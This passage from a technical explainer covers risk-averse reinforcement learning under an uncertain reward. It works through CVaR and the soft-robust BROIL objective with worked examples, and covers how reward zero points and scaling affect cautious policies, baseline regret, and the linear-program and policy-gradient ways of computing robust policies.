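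CVaR is also a concave function of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so the learner doesn't have to search through subsets of hypotheses. The usual definition of CVaR, however, is the average of all returns at or below VaR, and it fails for the discrete samples that a random walk over rewards produces. In the Pointmass example VaR at 0.95 is −40. The average of all returns at or below −40 is −270, but those returns make up the worst 10% of the distribution, not the worst 5%. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, which is correct for any distribution:

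CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }.

At σ = −40 the expression equals −40 − (0.05 × 460)/0.05 = −500. At σ = 0 it equals −540. No σ gives more than −500, so the maximum is −500, which is the correct answer. For a finite list of returns, trying each return as σ is enough to find the maximum.

The formula does not correct for having too few samples. With 20 equally weighted samples, CVaR at 0.95 is the return under the worst one. If those samples came independently from the Pointmass distribution, 36% of sets would contain no −500, and the estimated CVaR would average about −330. The estimate is too optimistic on average, though the error disappears as the number of samples grows.

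CVaR is also the lowest average return that an opponent can produce by changing the probabilities of the hypotheses without multiplying any of them by more than 1/(1 − α). At α = 0.95 the limit is a factor of 20, so the opponent can raise the −500 hypothesis from 5% to certainty. At α = 0.90 the limit is a factor of 10, so the opponent gives the −500 and −40 hypotheses half the probability each, and the average is −270.

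### Through the gray region or around it

Suppose the direct route has n gray steps, while a detour avoids them all but costs c more in distance penalties. The gray steps add nb to the return of the direct route, and b is the same at every step under a given hypothesis. Their mean is therefore 5n and their CVaR at 0.95 is −500n. The extra cost of the detour is the same under every hypothesis, so it lowers both the mean and the CVaR by c. The direct route wins if

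5nλ − 500n(1 − λ) > −c, which means λ > (500n − c)/(505n).

With ten gray steps and a detour that reduces reward by 500, the threshold is 0.89. If the detour barely reduces reward, the robot should avoid the gray region unless λ is above about 0.99, because a 5% chance of a very large loss outweighs a small average gain at almost any λ. At α = 0.90, the threshold is (270n − c)/(275n), or 0.80 for the ten-step route and 500-point detour.

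A robot can also cut across a corner of the region. Under the same objective, avoiding a gray step is worth 500 − 505λ, which is 500 at λ = 0 and 273 at λ = 0.45. The best path therefore moves outwards until the penalty for avoiding one more gray step exceeds this value.

The trained policies behaved as this calculation suggests. Javed and colleagues ran the task at α = 0.96, where the CVaR of a gray step is still −500. At high values of λ, their robot drove straight through the gray region. At λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low values it took a longer path that avoided the region almost entirely. When they replaced CVaR with entropic risk, the robot still crossed the edge of the region at λ = 0 and 0.2.

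The printed reward formula for Pointmass subtracts b, which conflicts with the text. The text describes the gray region as favourable on average, because b has a mean of +5, but with some chance of being highly unfavourable to cross. Both descriptions require adding b. Subtracting it would turn b = −500 into a bonus of 500 and give a gray step a mean of −5 and a CVaR of −50, so the robot would lose a little on average and never a very large amount.

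Javed and colleagues also found that λ had little or no effect when α was 0.8 or lower. At α = 0.8 the CVaR of a gray step is −135, so even lowering λ to 0 makes avoiding the step worth only 135. That is about half of what it is worth at α = 0.95 and λ = 0.45, where the robot went only part of the way around.

### A cart, an arm and an ageing machine

The same researchers tried two other tasks with a known distribution over rewards. In one, CartPole, a cart moves along a track while balancing a pole. They replaced the usual reward with b times the cart's position, where b takes seven equally likely, evenly spaced values from −1 to 0.2. The mean of b is −0.4, so the left side of the track, where positions are negative, gives positive reward on average but negative reward when b = 0.2. For a cart that stays at distance d left of the centre, the mean reward is 0.4d per step and the CVaR at 0.95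 is −0.2d, so the left should be the better choice when λ is above one third and the centre when it is below. In training, lowering λ improved the CVaR and reduced the average return.

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target on a table that has a region where the reward is uncertain. Inside the region, the arm has an 80% chance of a bonus of 2, a 10% chance of a penalty of 2, and a 10% chance of no change. The mean is +1.4, and the CVaR at the experiment's level of 0.9 is −2. Ignoring the distance to the target, entering the region is worthwhile only when λ is above 0.59. Javed and colleagues reported that the arm entered the region in fewer episodes as λ fell.

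Brown and colleagues had already tested the objective in 2020 on a factory machine with four stages of wear. At each stage, the policy can replace parts at a roughly known cost or do nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows with wear. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaced parts. At λ = 0, it always replaced them at the last stage and randomised at the two middle stages. Randomising can improve CVaR because replacing parts and doing nothing are costly under different hypotheses, and a mixture avoids the full cost of either. The cautious policies had a slightly lower average return but a much shorter tail of losses.

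In all of these tests, the researchers gave the learner the correct distribution over rewards. The results are good evidence that λ controls caution as intended, but they do not establish that hedging improves performance when the distribution comes from a few preferences and may be wrong.

### How the gap changes as data accumulate

A risk-averse learner values a policy below its average, and the difference depends on how much it still doesn't know. Wu and colleagues worked out the size of this gap for a single fixed decision and a large number N of independent observations. They write about costs. For returns, the signs are reversed and their result becomes

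CVaR_α ≈ true value − κσ/√N + noise.

Here σ measures the uncertainty about the decision's value after one observation, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ/√N. The multiplier κ depends only on α and is 1.75 at α = 0.90, 2.06 at 0.95 and 2.67 at 0.99. For the soft-robust objective, the gap is multiplied by 1 − λ. Quadrupling the data halves the gap, so the learner becomes less cautious even if λ stays the same. The noise shrinks at the same rate, so at α = 0.95 the risk-averse value will still be higher than the true value in about 2% of datasets, compared with half for the posterior mean.

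Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for sequences of decisions. The risk-averse value is lower than the true value on average, by an amount that grows with α and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Their theorem assumes a known reward and unknown transition probabilities. It also applies CVaR at every step, whereas the soft-robust objective applies it once to the whole return.

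They treat uncertain rewards separately, in one-step problems where the learner picks an option and sees its reward. Each option has its own penalty, which falls as the learner tries that option. A cautious learner may never try an unfamiliar option and therefore never learn about it, so their algorithm chooses using random draws from the posterior.

A learner with ranked demonstrations can't rely on this shrinkage, because both results assume that the data keep providing information about everything relevant to the policy. In the courtyard, more runs of the same kind would not shrink the risk penalty on puddles, or the penalty from not knowing how to divide credit between litter and paving. Even for features the runs do cover, an approximation for large N is a poor guide to the size of the gap when there are only three to five preferences.

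Where the data are uninformative, the posterior depends on the prior. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, address this dependence by asking how small a learner can keep the CVaR of its total shortfall from the best policy under the least favourable prior. Their learner interacts with its environment over many episodes, so the bounds do not carry over directly to a fixed set of ranked demonstrations.

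### Mean, worst case or compromise

The argument for maximising the mean comes from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. If the return measures everything the user cares about, −500 already includes how bad a wrecked robot is, and giving that outcome extra weight counts the harm twice. A user with many unrelated jobs and accurate posteriors would also do best overall by maximising the mean in each. This argument is weaker when a thousand robots share one learned reward function, because the same error affects all of them and cannot average out.

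Expected utility also requires probabilities. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, describes using it when the decision-maker knows the probabilities or thinks it suitable to act as if she did. After three preferences, a learner's probabilities for an unseen feature are still the ones its designer put in. This is the best argument for worst-case planning, which requires only a list of possibilities. Worst-case planning also suits a user who can't recover from a single disaster.

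*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) gives experimental evidence for some form of caution. Two agents planned routes using a fixed dataset that covered ordinary cells well but contained few observations of a hazard. The agent that maximised CVaR using single best estimates was unsafe for as long as the hazard was under-observed. The agent that kept a set of plausible distributions for each cell avoided the hazardous shortcut throughout. Both had the same attitude to risk, so the difference came from whether the agent represented what it did not know.

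Pure worst-case planning is much more cautious than this experiment supports. In Pointmass it gives the same answer whether the −500 hypothesis has a probability of 5% or one in a million. Wu and colleagues warn that such methods can perform poorly in scenarios far more realistic than the worst one. Preference data make the problem worse, because under the Bradley-Terry likelihood with a finite β, no reward function's probability reaches zero, however many labels it contradicts. A strict worst case over the posterior is then the same as one over the prior, so the preferences have no effect. In practice an algorithm takes the worst of a finite sample, so the policy tends to become more cautious as the sample grows.

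The soft-robust objective avoids this problem because improbable hypotheses have little influence on it, but it requires choosing α and λ and makes planning harder. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) found that, among risk measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, standard step-by-step planning works only for the mean, the worst case and the best case. They assumed known rewards and uncertain transitions, and other methods are available when rewards are uncertain. Brown and colleagues note that their algorithm does not guarantee safety, since it protects only against the uncertainty in the learner's posterior.

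### What a λ below 1 expresses

An expected-utility maximiser would set λ to 1 if returns were true utilities. Learned returns are not, which is one reason to set λ lower. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference in returns measures how reliably the judge would prefer one run to the other, not what risk the judge would accept to get the better one. The caretaker might be equally certain that a clean courtyard is better than a littered one and that an intact robot is better than a wrecked one, yet care far more about the robot. Fixing the overall size of the weights also limits how large any loss can be. On this view, lowering λ roughly corrects for harms that the learned reward understates.

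At λ = 0.45 and α = 0.95, a gray step is worth −273. A learner that maximised the mean would give it the same value if it believed the −500 hypothesis had a probability of 57% instead of 5%. A user who finds 57% absurdly high has a reason to raise λ.

Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality*, argues that λ could express something legitimate even if the returns were perfect utilities, although she does not discuss this objective. She holds that a rational agent may care about global properties of an action, such as its worst possible outcome. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains where this enters the mathematics. Expected utility can start from the worst outcome and add each improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. For a gray step this gives

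−500 + 0.95 × 460 + 0.90 × 40 + 0.70 × 40 + 0.40 × 10 = 5.

Buchak's theory replaces each probability p with r(p), where r represents the agent's attitude to risk. The soft-robust objective is the special case r(p) = λp + (1 − λ) · max(0, (p − α)/(1 − α)). At λ = 0.45 and α = 0.95, the 0.95 in the sum becomes 0.43 and the total is again −273. λ describes how the user trades security against average gain, separately from how much the user values each outcome.

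Giving extra weight to the bad cases can let losses the robot can't influence change what it does, a problem that expected utility avoids. Suppose a separate 5% of the posterior says that the robot loses 10,000 on the job whichever route it takes, and that gray steps are worth 50. At α = 0.95 this hypothesis fills the entire tail. Even at λ = 0, where only the tail counts, the robot now crosses a ten-step gray region because crossing improves its return there, despite the 5% chance of losing 500 per step. The 10,000 doesn't affect the choice of a robot that maximises expected return, since it lowers both routes equally. Subtracting a reference policy's return under the same hypothesis would remove the unavoidable loss before the learner selects the bad cases.

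## What each return is compared with

The soft-robust objective finds the bad cases by comparing a policy's returns across reward hypotheses. A return of −20 under one hypothesis counts as worse than +30 under another, even if no policy could do better than −20 under the first. The comparison therefore depends on each hypothesis's zero point and unit size. Rankings of equal-length demonstrations provide little information about the unit size and none about the zero point.

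### Two rewards that agree about every policy

Suppose the litter robot from the three-preference example always runs for 100 steps, and every step is either gray or white. The gray-penalty reward has weights (−0.5, 0, 0.5) on GRAY, WHITE and TRASH, and the white-bonus reward has weights (0, 0.5, 0.5). A policy with g gray steps and t pieces of trash has a return of −0.5g + 0.5t under the gray-penalty reward. Under the white-bonus reward, its return is 0.5(100 − g) + 0.5t, or 50 − 0.5g + 0.5t. The white-bonus return is 50 higher for every policy, so any two policies have the same ranking and the same difference in return under both rewards.

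They can still lead a cautious learner to different decisions. Add a region-only reward, (−0.8, 0.2, 0), which ignores trash and gives a return of 20 − g. Its likelihood on the three preferences would be 0.50, against 0.92 for each of the others, so the preferences don't rule it out. The table compares two policies and a demonstrator:

| Policy | Gray steps | Trash | Gray-penalty return | White-bonus return | Region-only return |
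|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 4 | 12 | 4 | 54 | 16 |
| Careful | 0 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 20 |
| Demonstrator | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 51.5 | 18 |

Suppose the posterior contains only the gray-penalty and region-only rewards, each with a probability of at least 5%. At λ = 0 and α = 0.95, the learner values each policy by the lower of its two returns, which is 4 for the bold policy and 3 for the careful one, so it chooses the bold policy. If the white-bonus reward replaces the gray-penalty reward, the values become 16 for the bold policy and 20 for the careful one. The learner then chooses the careful policy, even though the white-bonus and gray-penalty rewards rank all policies in the same order.

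When the posterior includes all three rewards, the gray-penalty reward makes up the entire tail, and the learner chooses the bold policy again. The region-only reward then has no influence, even though it is the only one under which the bold policy does worse than the demonstrator.

Adding 50 to every return under one hypothesis raises the mean of every policy by the same amount, so a learner with λ = 1 still makes the same choice. But the mean depends on the units, because doubling all the weights of one hypothesis doubles its influence on the average.

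It is less clear whether the arithmetic applies to TrashBot, the litter-collecting task of Javed and colleagues. Episodes last 100 steps, and the features are GRAY, WHITE and TRASH. They describe gray boundary regions and a white region, but do not state that every step falls in one or the other. If every step does, the zero point probably affected their results, because they applied CVaR to the plain return. A policy that stays on white and collects eight pieces of trash has a return of 100 times the WHITE weight plus 8 times the TRASH weight. Lowering the WHITE weight by 0.1 lowers that return by 10, while lowering the TRASH weight from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 8. The tail would then consist mainly of hypotheses with low WHITE weights.

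Javed and colleagues credit the robot's success to hypotheses with negative WHITE weights, under which it can't earn reward just by staying on white. But if every step is gray or white, the best policy depends only on the TRASH weight and the gap between the WHITE and GRAY weights, not on the sign of the WHITE weight. Hypotheses with low WHITE weights also tended to have higher TRASH weights, so caution may have helped partly because the hypotheses with the lowest zero points happened to be ones that reward trash more. Rerunning the task without the shift would test this explanation.

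### What preferences can determine

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a framework for measuring differences between reward functions, use a theorem that gives every change that leaves the ranking of policies intact. It covers problems with finitely many states and actions, where a discount factor γ below 1 reduces the value of later rewards. Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of these changes:

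- Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant.
- Potential shaping assigns a number h(s) to each state and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
- S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

Over a whole run, the terms that potential shaping adds cancel out except for −h at the starting state, which no policy can influence, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. A constant bonus per step is an example if runs never end. If the robot can reach a terminal state, h has to be zero there, and a constant bonus changes the ranking of policies. Scaling and potential shaping can affect CVaR, but S′-redistribution can't, because it doesn't change any expected return.

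*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much of this ambiguity unlimited preference data would remove for several kinds of comparison. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known β, comparisons between complete runs determine every difference in return. They do not determine a constant added to every run's return, or the rewards for anything that cannot happen in the environment where the runs take place. In the courtyard, that includes the reward for driving through a puddle if puddles form only after the demonstrations.

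Comparisons between fragments of any length also determine the shift, because the judge can compare a single step with no step. Error-free labels, however, leave the scale undetermined too, because they give only the order of two returns. The frequency of a judge's mistakes indicates how far apart the returns are.

These theorems assume unlimited data and a judge whose errors have exactly the assumed form. A learner with three labels and a guessed β is far from meeting either assumption. Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts also leave open what happens when all the runs must have similar lengths. If every run lasts exactly 100 steps, the labels cannot determine the reward's zero point, because a bonus of c per step adds 100c to both returns in every pair and so changes no label's probability.

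*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives the usual condition for identifying the weights of a linear reward: the feature differences between compared runs must span the whole feature space. If gray and white steps always add up to 100, the differences cannot span it, however many pairs the judge labels. *UBP2* (2026), a method for planning with learned preferences, therefore treats its reward as one of a class that would produce the same preferences, and does not claim to recover the true one.

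Absolute judgements are one way to fix the zero point. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models both the mean and the variance of the reward for a language model's response. Preferences alone cannot identify both, but preferences combined with comparisons of single responses against two fixed thresholds can. In the courtyard example, this would mean asking the caretaker whether a run was acceptable, as well as whether it beat another run.

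Another way is to measure each return relative to a reference. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that comparisons between items determine their utilities only up to a shift, and that subtracting the utility of a chosen reference item removes this ambiguity.

### Subtracting the demonstrator's return

In BROIL, the natural reference is the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues allow the objective to use baseline regret in place of the return. Baseline regret is the learner's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis. Despite the name, higher is better, and a positive value means the learner outperforms the demonstrator.

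Subtracting the demonstrator's row from the other rows of the earlier table leaves the bold policy with 2.5, 2.5 and −2, and the careful policy with 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The gray-penalty and white-bonus columns are now identical. The careful policy wins at λ = 0 whether the posterior contains one of those two rewards or both, because the bold policy's −2 under the region-only reward now counts as a risk.

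For a linear reward, the subtraction takes place feature by feature. If Φ_π is the vector of the policy's average feature counts and Φ_E is the demonstrator's, then

baseline regret = w·Φ_π − w·Φ_E = Σ_j w_j (Φ_π,j − Φ_E,j).

If the policy meets feature j as often as the demonstrator did, the term for j is zero, and uncertainty about w_j adds no risk. If the policy drives through a puddle three times and the demonstrator never did, the term is three times the puddle weight, which could be anywhere from −3 to +3 if the weight ranges from −1 to +1. Avoiding something that the demonstrator sought out also adds risk if its weight might be positive.

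If the learner is unsure how much paving is worth, every step on the paving makes its plain return more uncertain, even if the demonstrator never left the paving. A learner that maximises the CVaR of its plain return may leave the paving to reduce that uncertainty, whereas a learner that uses baseline regret can safely stay.

The learner can still beat the demonstrator. If the weight on trash is positive under nearly every hypothesis, picking up more trash raises the baseline regret in the tail as well as on average. Javed and colleagues describe the resulting policy as a mixture that imitates the demonstration where the weights are uncertain and departs from it where the posterior gives high probability to something being good or bad. As in the worst-case method of Syed and colleagues, exact imitation scores zero under every hypothesis, so if the robot can reproduce the demonstrator's feature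 counts, the best policy at λ = 0 has a CVaR of at least zero. This bound is only as reliable as the posterior and the estimate of Φ_E.

With ranked demonstrations, someone must also choose which ones to use as the baseline. The formula in Javed and colleagues' appendix averages the feature counts of all the demonstrations. In the courtyard, the three runs average two pieces of litter, eight steps on the paving and two in the flower beds, the same as the middle run, B. A robot could then spend two steps in the beds without adding any risk. If the baseline were only the top-ranked run, every step in the beds would be a departure from it, so this seems the better choice when the ranking is reliable.

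### A shortcut through a red cell

Brown and colleagues compared the plain return with baseline regret in a small grid of white and red cells. The learner does not know the penalty for either colour, and the run ends when the learner reaches an exit in the bottom right corner. The only demonstration is a path over white cells to the exit. It suggests that white is better than red and that reaching the exit is good, but it includes no actions from the top right, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red.

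Brown and colleagues used no ranked pairs in this test. They drew 2,000 reward functions with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and set α to 0.95. At λ = 0, the version that uses plain returns took a shortcut through a red cell at the far right, while the baseline-regret version avoided red cells completely. As λ rose, the baseline-regret version tended more toward the shortcut. At λ = 1, both versions maximise the mean reward, which also favoured a shortcut.

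A simplified calculation shows why the more cautious-sounding setting can lead to the red cell. Suppose the shortcut crosses one red cell and one white cell, while the detour crosses five white cells, and ignore discounting:

| Hypothesis | White cell | Red cell | Return of shortcut | Return of detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both colours costly | −0.7 | −0.71 | −1.41 | −3.5 |
| Red much worse | −0.1 | −0.99 | −1.09 | −0.5 |

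The lowest return is −1.41 for the shortcut and −3.5 for the detour, so a learner that maximises its lowest return takes the shortcut. If the demonstrator also crossed five white cells, the detour has a baseline regret of zero under both hypotheses. The shortcut's baseline regret is +2.09 if both colours carry a penalty but −0.59 if red is much worse, so the detour has the better worst case.

The zero point of the reward matters in this grid because the robot can end the run, so adding a constant bonus to every step would change the best policy. Plain returns suit a user who wants to limit total cost, whatever its source, while baseline regret suits one who already accepts the demonstrator's costs and wants to avoid doing worse. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work that found regret more appropriate when a good baseline policy is available.

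The comparison also includes two older methods. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt) looks for the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrator's feature counts. Its policy sometimes crossed red cells and sometimes moved away from the exit. LPAL, the linear program of Syed and colleagues, always avoided red, but trying to match the feature counts exactly made its policy highly random, and it did not always leave quickly.

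Both versions of BROIL did much better than MaxEnt and LPAL across the posterior. Brown and colleagues measured the distribution of returns, or of baseline regret, over the posterior to avoid committing to one true reward. But BROIL optimised against that same posterior, so the result is weak evidence of better performance in practice.

The comparison also puts LPAL at a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues ran it without specifying which features are good or bad, and without that information its worst-case policy can at best match the demonstrator, even where the evidence is clear.

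### How to set the units

Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels any constant added to all returns, but it doesn't remove the effect of scale. Doubling all the weights of a hypothesis doubles its baseline regret, which makes its losses more likely to fall in the tail. Fixing the size of the weights limits this effect, but the result depends on how size is measured. The L1 length is the sum of the absolute weights, and the L2 length is the square root of the sum of their squares. Brown and colleagues fixed the L2 length at 1 in the grid. Javed and colleagues report an L1 length of 1 in their appendix, but an L2 length of 1 where they discuss the simulated arm.

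Scaling the weights to unit L1 length rather than unit L2 length can change which hypotheses are in the tail. Suppose a policy falls 12 units short of the demonstrator on one feature and 10 units short on each of two others. If only the first feature matters, the policy's baseline regret is −12 under either norm. If only the other two matter, and matter equally, their weights are 0.5 each under L1 and about 0.71 each under L2, so the baseline regret is −10 under L1 and about −14.1 under L2. The worst case is therefore the single-feature hypothesis under L1 and the two-feature hypothesis under L2.

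When k features matter equally, L2 normalization makes returns √k times larger than L1 does, or eight times larger for the 64 learned features in the Atari experiments. Switching to L2 also changes the posterior if β stays the same. In the three-preference example, the white-bonus reward gave the first preference a probability of 0.924. With an L2 length of 1, it gives 0.972, while a reward that depends only on WHITE still gives 0.5.

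Normalising the weights to a fixed length can put rewards on different scales even when they rank all policies the same way. The weights (0.5, 1, 0.5) differ from the white-bonus weights (0, 0.5, 0.5) only by a bonus of 0.5 per step. Their L1 length is 2, so normalising them to length 1 gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). This halves every difference in return between policies, and subtracting the demonstrator's return afterwards does not undo the halving.

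STARC avoids the problem by removing the shift before it sets the scale. One of its methods chooses a reference policy and calculates V(s), the expected future return from each state when following that policy. It then replaces the reward with the expected value of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).

This is potential shaping with h = V, so it subtracts the reference policy's return from every policy's return. If the reference policy is the demonstrator's, the new return equals the baseline regret. The method then divides the new reward by its size. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that two rewards are identical after these steps if and only if they rank all policies the same way.

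Skalse, Motwani and colleagues designed this to measure the distance between rewards, but the same order of operations would suit a hedging learner. It requires an estimate of V for every hypothesis, which takes more computation than normalising a list of weights. Giving every hypothesis the same size is also still a convention, because it assumes that the stakes are similar under all of them, and a few rankings cannot confirm that.

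### Other points of reference

The same choice arises in inverse reward design. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously with the distribution that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer from a designer's reward. The planner can maximise the worst-case reward in each state separately or over a whole trajectory, or it can compare each state's reward with that of some baseline features. Taking the worst case in each state is more pessimistic than taking it over a trajectory, because a different hypothesis can apply at every step.

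Baseline features would also work for the litter robot. If the reference is a white cell without trash, the gray-penalty and white-bonus rewards both give −0.5 for a gray step, 0 for a white step and +0.5 for a piece of trash. This method needs no demonstrator, but it is safe only when all runs have the same length, because subtracting an amount at every step penalises or rewards longer runs. Subtracting the demonstrator's total return does not have this effect.

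A learner can also compare a policy's return under each reward hypothesis with the best return possible under that hypothesis. Minimax regret chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The zero point again doesn't matter, because shifting it changes the best return and every other return by the same amount. The units still matter, as they do for baseline regret.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), which Regan and Boutilier first presented in 2009, provides evidence for this approach. Their learner asks questions to narrow down an uncertain reward. They compared minimax regret with maximin, which maximises the worst plain return, using the same two strategies for choosing questions. On randomly generated problems, the minimax-regret policies had much lower regret under the true reward. This measure favours minimax regret because the method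 is designed to bound regret, but it is also a reasonable measure of what a user loses by not knowing the reward.

Minimax regret and baseline regret can lead to different policies. In the simplified grid, the best route is the shortcut if both colours are penalised and the detour if red is much worse. The shortcut could fall short of the best route by 0.59 and the detour by 2.09, so minimax regret favours the shortcut. Baseline regret favours the detour because a missed improvement on the demonstrator is not a loss under that measure. This makes minimax regret more useful when the demonstrations are poor, but it requires the optimal return under every hypothesis. With 2,000 sampled rewards, that means solving 2,000 planning problems. Baseline regret uses the demonstrator's return instead, which for each reward is a single product of the weights and the stored feature counts.

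## Computing the robust policy

Scoring a policy under the soft-robust objective requires only its return under each reward hypothesis. Finding the best policy is harder, and the method depends on the environment and what the learner knows about it. If the environment has a finite number of states and the learner knows where each action leads, the linear program that Brown and colleagues published in 2020 finds the exact answer. If the states are continuous or the dynamics unknown, the learner has to run a policy, see how it does, and improve it in small steps, as in PG-BROIL, which Javed and colleagues published in 2021.

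### A linear program over visit frequencies

A planner could treat the action probabilities as the unknowns, but the return is a complicated function of them, because probabilities multiply along a trajectory. Brown and colleagues use a standard change of variables. Let u(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with each visit discounted by a factor γ for every step before it. The return under reward hypothesis i is then

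v_i = Σ r_i(s, a) u(s, a),

summed over all states and actions, which is linear in u.

Not every list of numbers is a possible set of visit frequencies, because a robot can't be in a far corner more often than it starts or arrives there. For every state s, the frequencies must satisfy

Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′),

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Any non-negative u that satisfies these equations belongs to some policy. To recover it, the planner divides u(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of taking action a there.

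That leaves CVaR, whose formula contains a maximum over σ and a max(0, ·) for each hypothesis. The program treats σ as another unknown and adds one more for each hypothesis, the shortfall z_i of its return below σ:

maximise λ Σ_i p_i v_i + (1 − λ) (σ − Σ_i p_i z_i / (1 − α))

subject to z_i ≥ σ − v_i and z_i ≥ 0 for every hypothesis, together with the conditions on u. Here p_i is the posterior probability of hypothesis i. Larger shortfalls lower the objective, so the solver sets each z_i to its smallest permitted value, max(0, σ − v_i), and the bracket becomes the CVaR of the policy. (The appendix of the 2020 paper prints a plus sign before the shortfall term. With that sign the objective would grow without limit as the shortfalls grew, so the minus sign in the main text is the correct one.) To use baseline regret, the planner subtracts the demonstrator's return from each v_i, which is a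 constant for each hypothesis.

An ordinary solver finds the global optimum of such a program in polynomial time because the soft-robust objective is a concave function of u. The mean is linear in u, and CVaR is the minimum of many linear functions, one for each permitted reweighting of the hypotheses. With a concave objective, if no small change to u improves it, then u is globally optimal.

The program also doesn't require the rewards in different states to vary independently. Each hypothesis is a complete reward function, so one with a low puddle weight lowers the reward at every puddle. Robust planners for uncertain transitions often have to assume independence between states to keep the problem tractable, which tends to make them more pessimistic.

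Hedging against an unknown reward can take less computation than hedging against chance. Under a given reward hypothesis, the average visit frequencies determine a policy's expected return, but not how much the return varies from run to run. Brown and colleagues solved a 60-by-60 grid (3,600 states) in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop. They cite a published time of two hours on a similar-sized grid for a method that applies CVaR to chance under a known reward. The comparison is rough because the two times come from different implementations of different problems.

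### Why the best hedge may be random

When the reward is known, some policy without any randomness is always optimal. This stops being true once the planner cares about CVaR. Take a single decision about a machine, with two equally probable hypotheses and constructed numbers:

| Policy | Return if parts are expensive | Return if breakdowns are expensive | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
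| Always replace | −10 | −4 | −7 | −10 |
| Never replace | −2 | −12 | −7 | −12 |
| Replace with probability 0.625 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

All three policies have the same mean. The mixture has a much better CVaR because the two pure policies do badly under different hypotheses, and mixing them averages their losses within each hypothesis before the planner selects the worst hypothesis.

Brown and colleagues' factory machine test case shows the same effect over a longer horizon. With four stages of wear, two actions and 2,000 sampled reward functions, its program has eight visit frequencies, one threshold and 2,000 shortfalls. At α = 0.99, the tail is the worst 20 samples. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low mean, so the risk-neutral policy never repairs. As λ falls, the long tail of that distribution counts for more and the policy becomes more likely to repair.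 At λ = 0 it always repairs at the last stage, where the tail is longest, and randomises at the second and third.

Randomising gives more protection the more often the policy runs. The factory in this test has many machines, so replacing parts with probability 0.625 means replacing them in about five machines out of eight, and the total cost is close to the average. If parts turn out to be expensive, the owner of a single machine who decides once will pay either 10 or 2, not the average of 7. The mixture scores as safe in both cases because the objective averages over the policy's own randomness before applying CVaR.

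### One update of PG-BROIL

The linear program needs the transition probabilities and a separate unknown for every state and action. A robot that moves through continuous space has neither a finite list of states nor, usually, a formula for its own dynamics. Javed and colleagues therefore represent the policy as a neural network with parameters θ and improve it by gradient ascent. Before training, they draw N reward hypotheses from the posterior. Each update then goes as follows:

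1. Run the current policy in the environment and record a batch of trajectories, or rollouts.
2. Score every rollout under every hypothesis. The average score under hypothesis i is the estimate of v_i.
3. Find the tail threshold σ\*, the value of σ that maximises σ − Σ_i p_i max(0, σ − v_i) / (1 − α). This expression is piecewise linear with corners at the v_i, so it is enough to try each v_i in turn.
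4. Give each hypothesis a weight. Every hypothesis gets λp_i, and those with v_i ≤ σ\* get an additional (1 − λ)p_i / (1 − α).
5. For each recorded step, add up the advantages of the chosen action under all the hypotheses, using these weights. An advantage is the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the policy's average from that state.
6. Change θ so that actions with a positive total become more probable and actions with a negative total less so.

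The published formula for the total in step 5 is

w_t = Σ_i p_i A_i(s_t, a_t) · (λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) · 1[v_i ≤ σ\*]),

where A_i is the advantage under hypothesis i and the indicator 1[·] equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Step 4 treats σ\* as fixed, although it depends on θ. For a continuous posterior, this does not affect the gradient, because σ\* already maximises the expression in step 3 and a small shift in it has no first-order effect. With a finite list of hypotheses, σ\* can be at a corner of that expression, where this argument fails and the weights can be wrong. Baseline regret subtracts the demonstrator's return, which does not depend on θ, so it leaves every gradient unchanged and affects only which hypotheses fall in the tail.

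Hedging requires no additional experience in the environment. A rollout depends on the policy and the dynamics, not on the reward used to score it, so the learner can score the same batch under any number of reward hypotheses. The scoring adds some computation, but little when the reward is linear. For three features and 20 hypotheses, scoring takes 60 multiplications once the learner has the average feature counts of the batch.

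For a fixed policy, the advantage is linear in the reward, so the weighted sum in step 5 is the advantage under a single blended reward, Σ_i q_i r_i, where q_i is the weight from step 4. Each update is an ordinary policy-gradient step on this blended reward. At λ = 1, the blend is the posterior mean reward, and PG-BROIL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning on it. At lower λ, the blend gives extra weight to the hypotheses under which the current policy does worst, so it changes as the policy changes.

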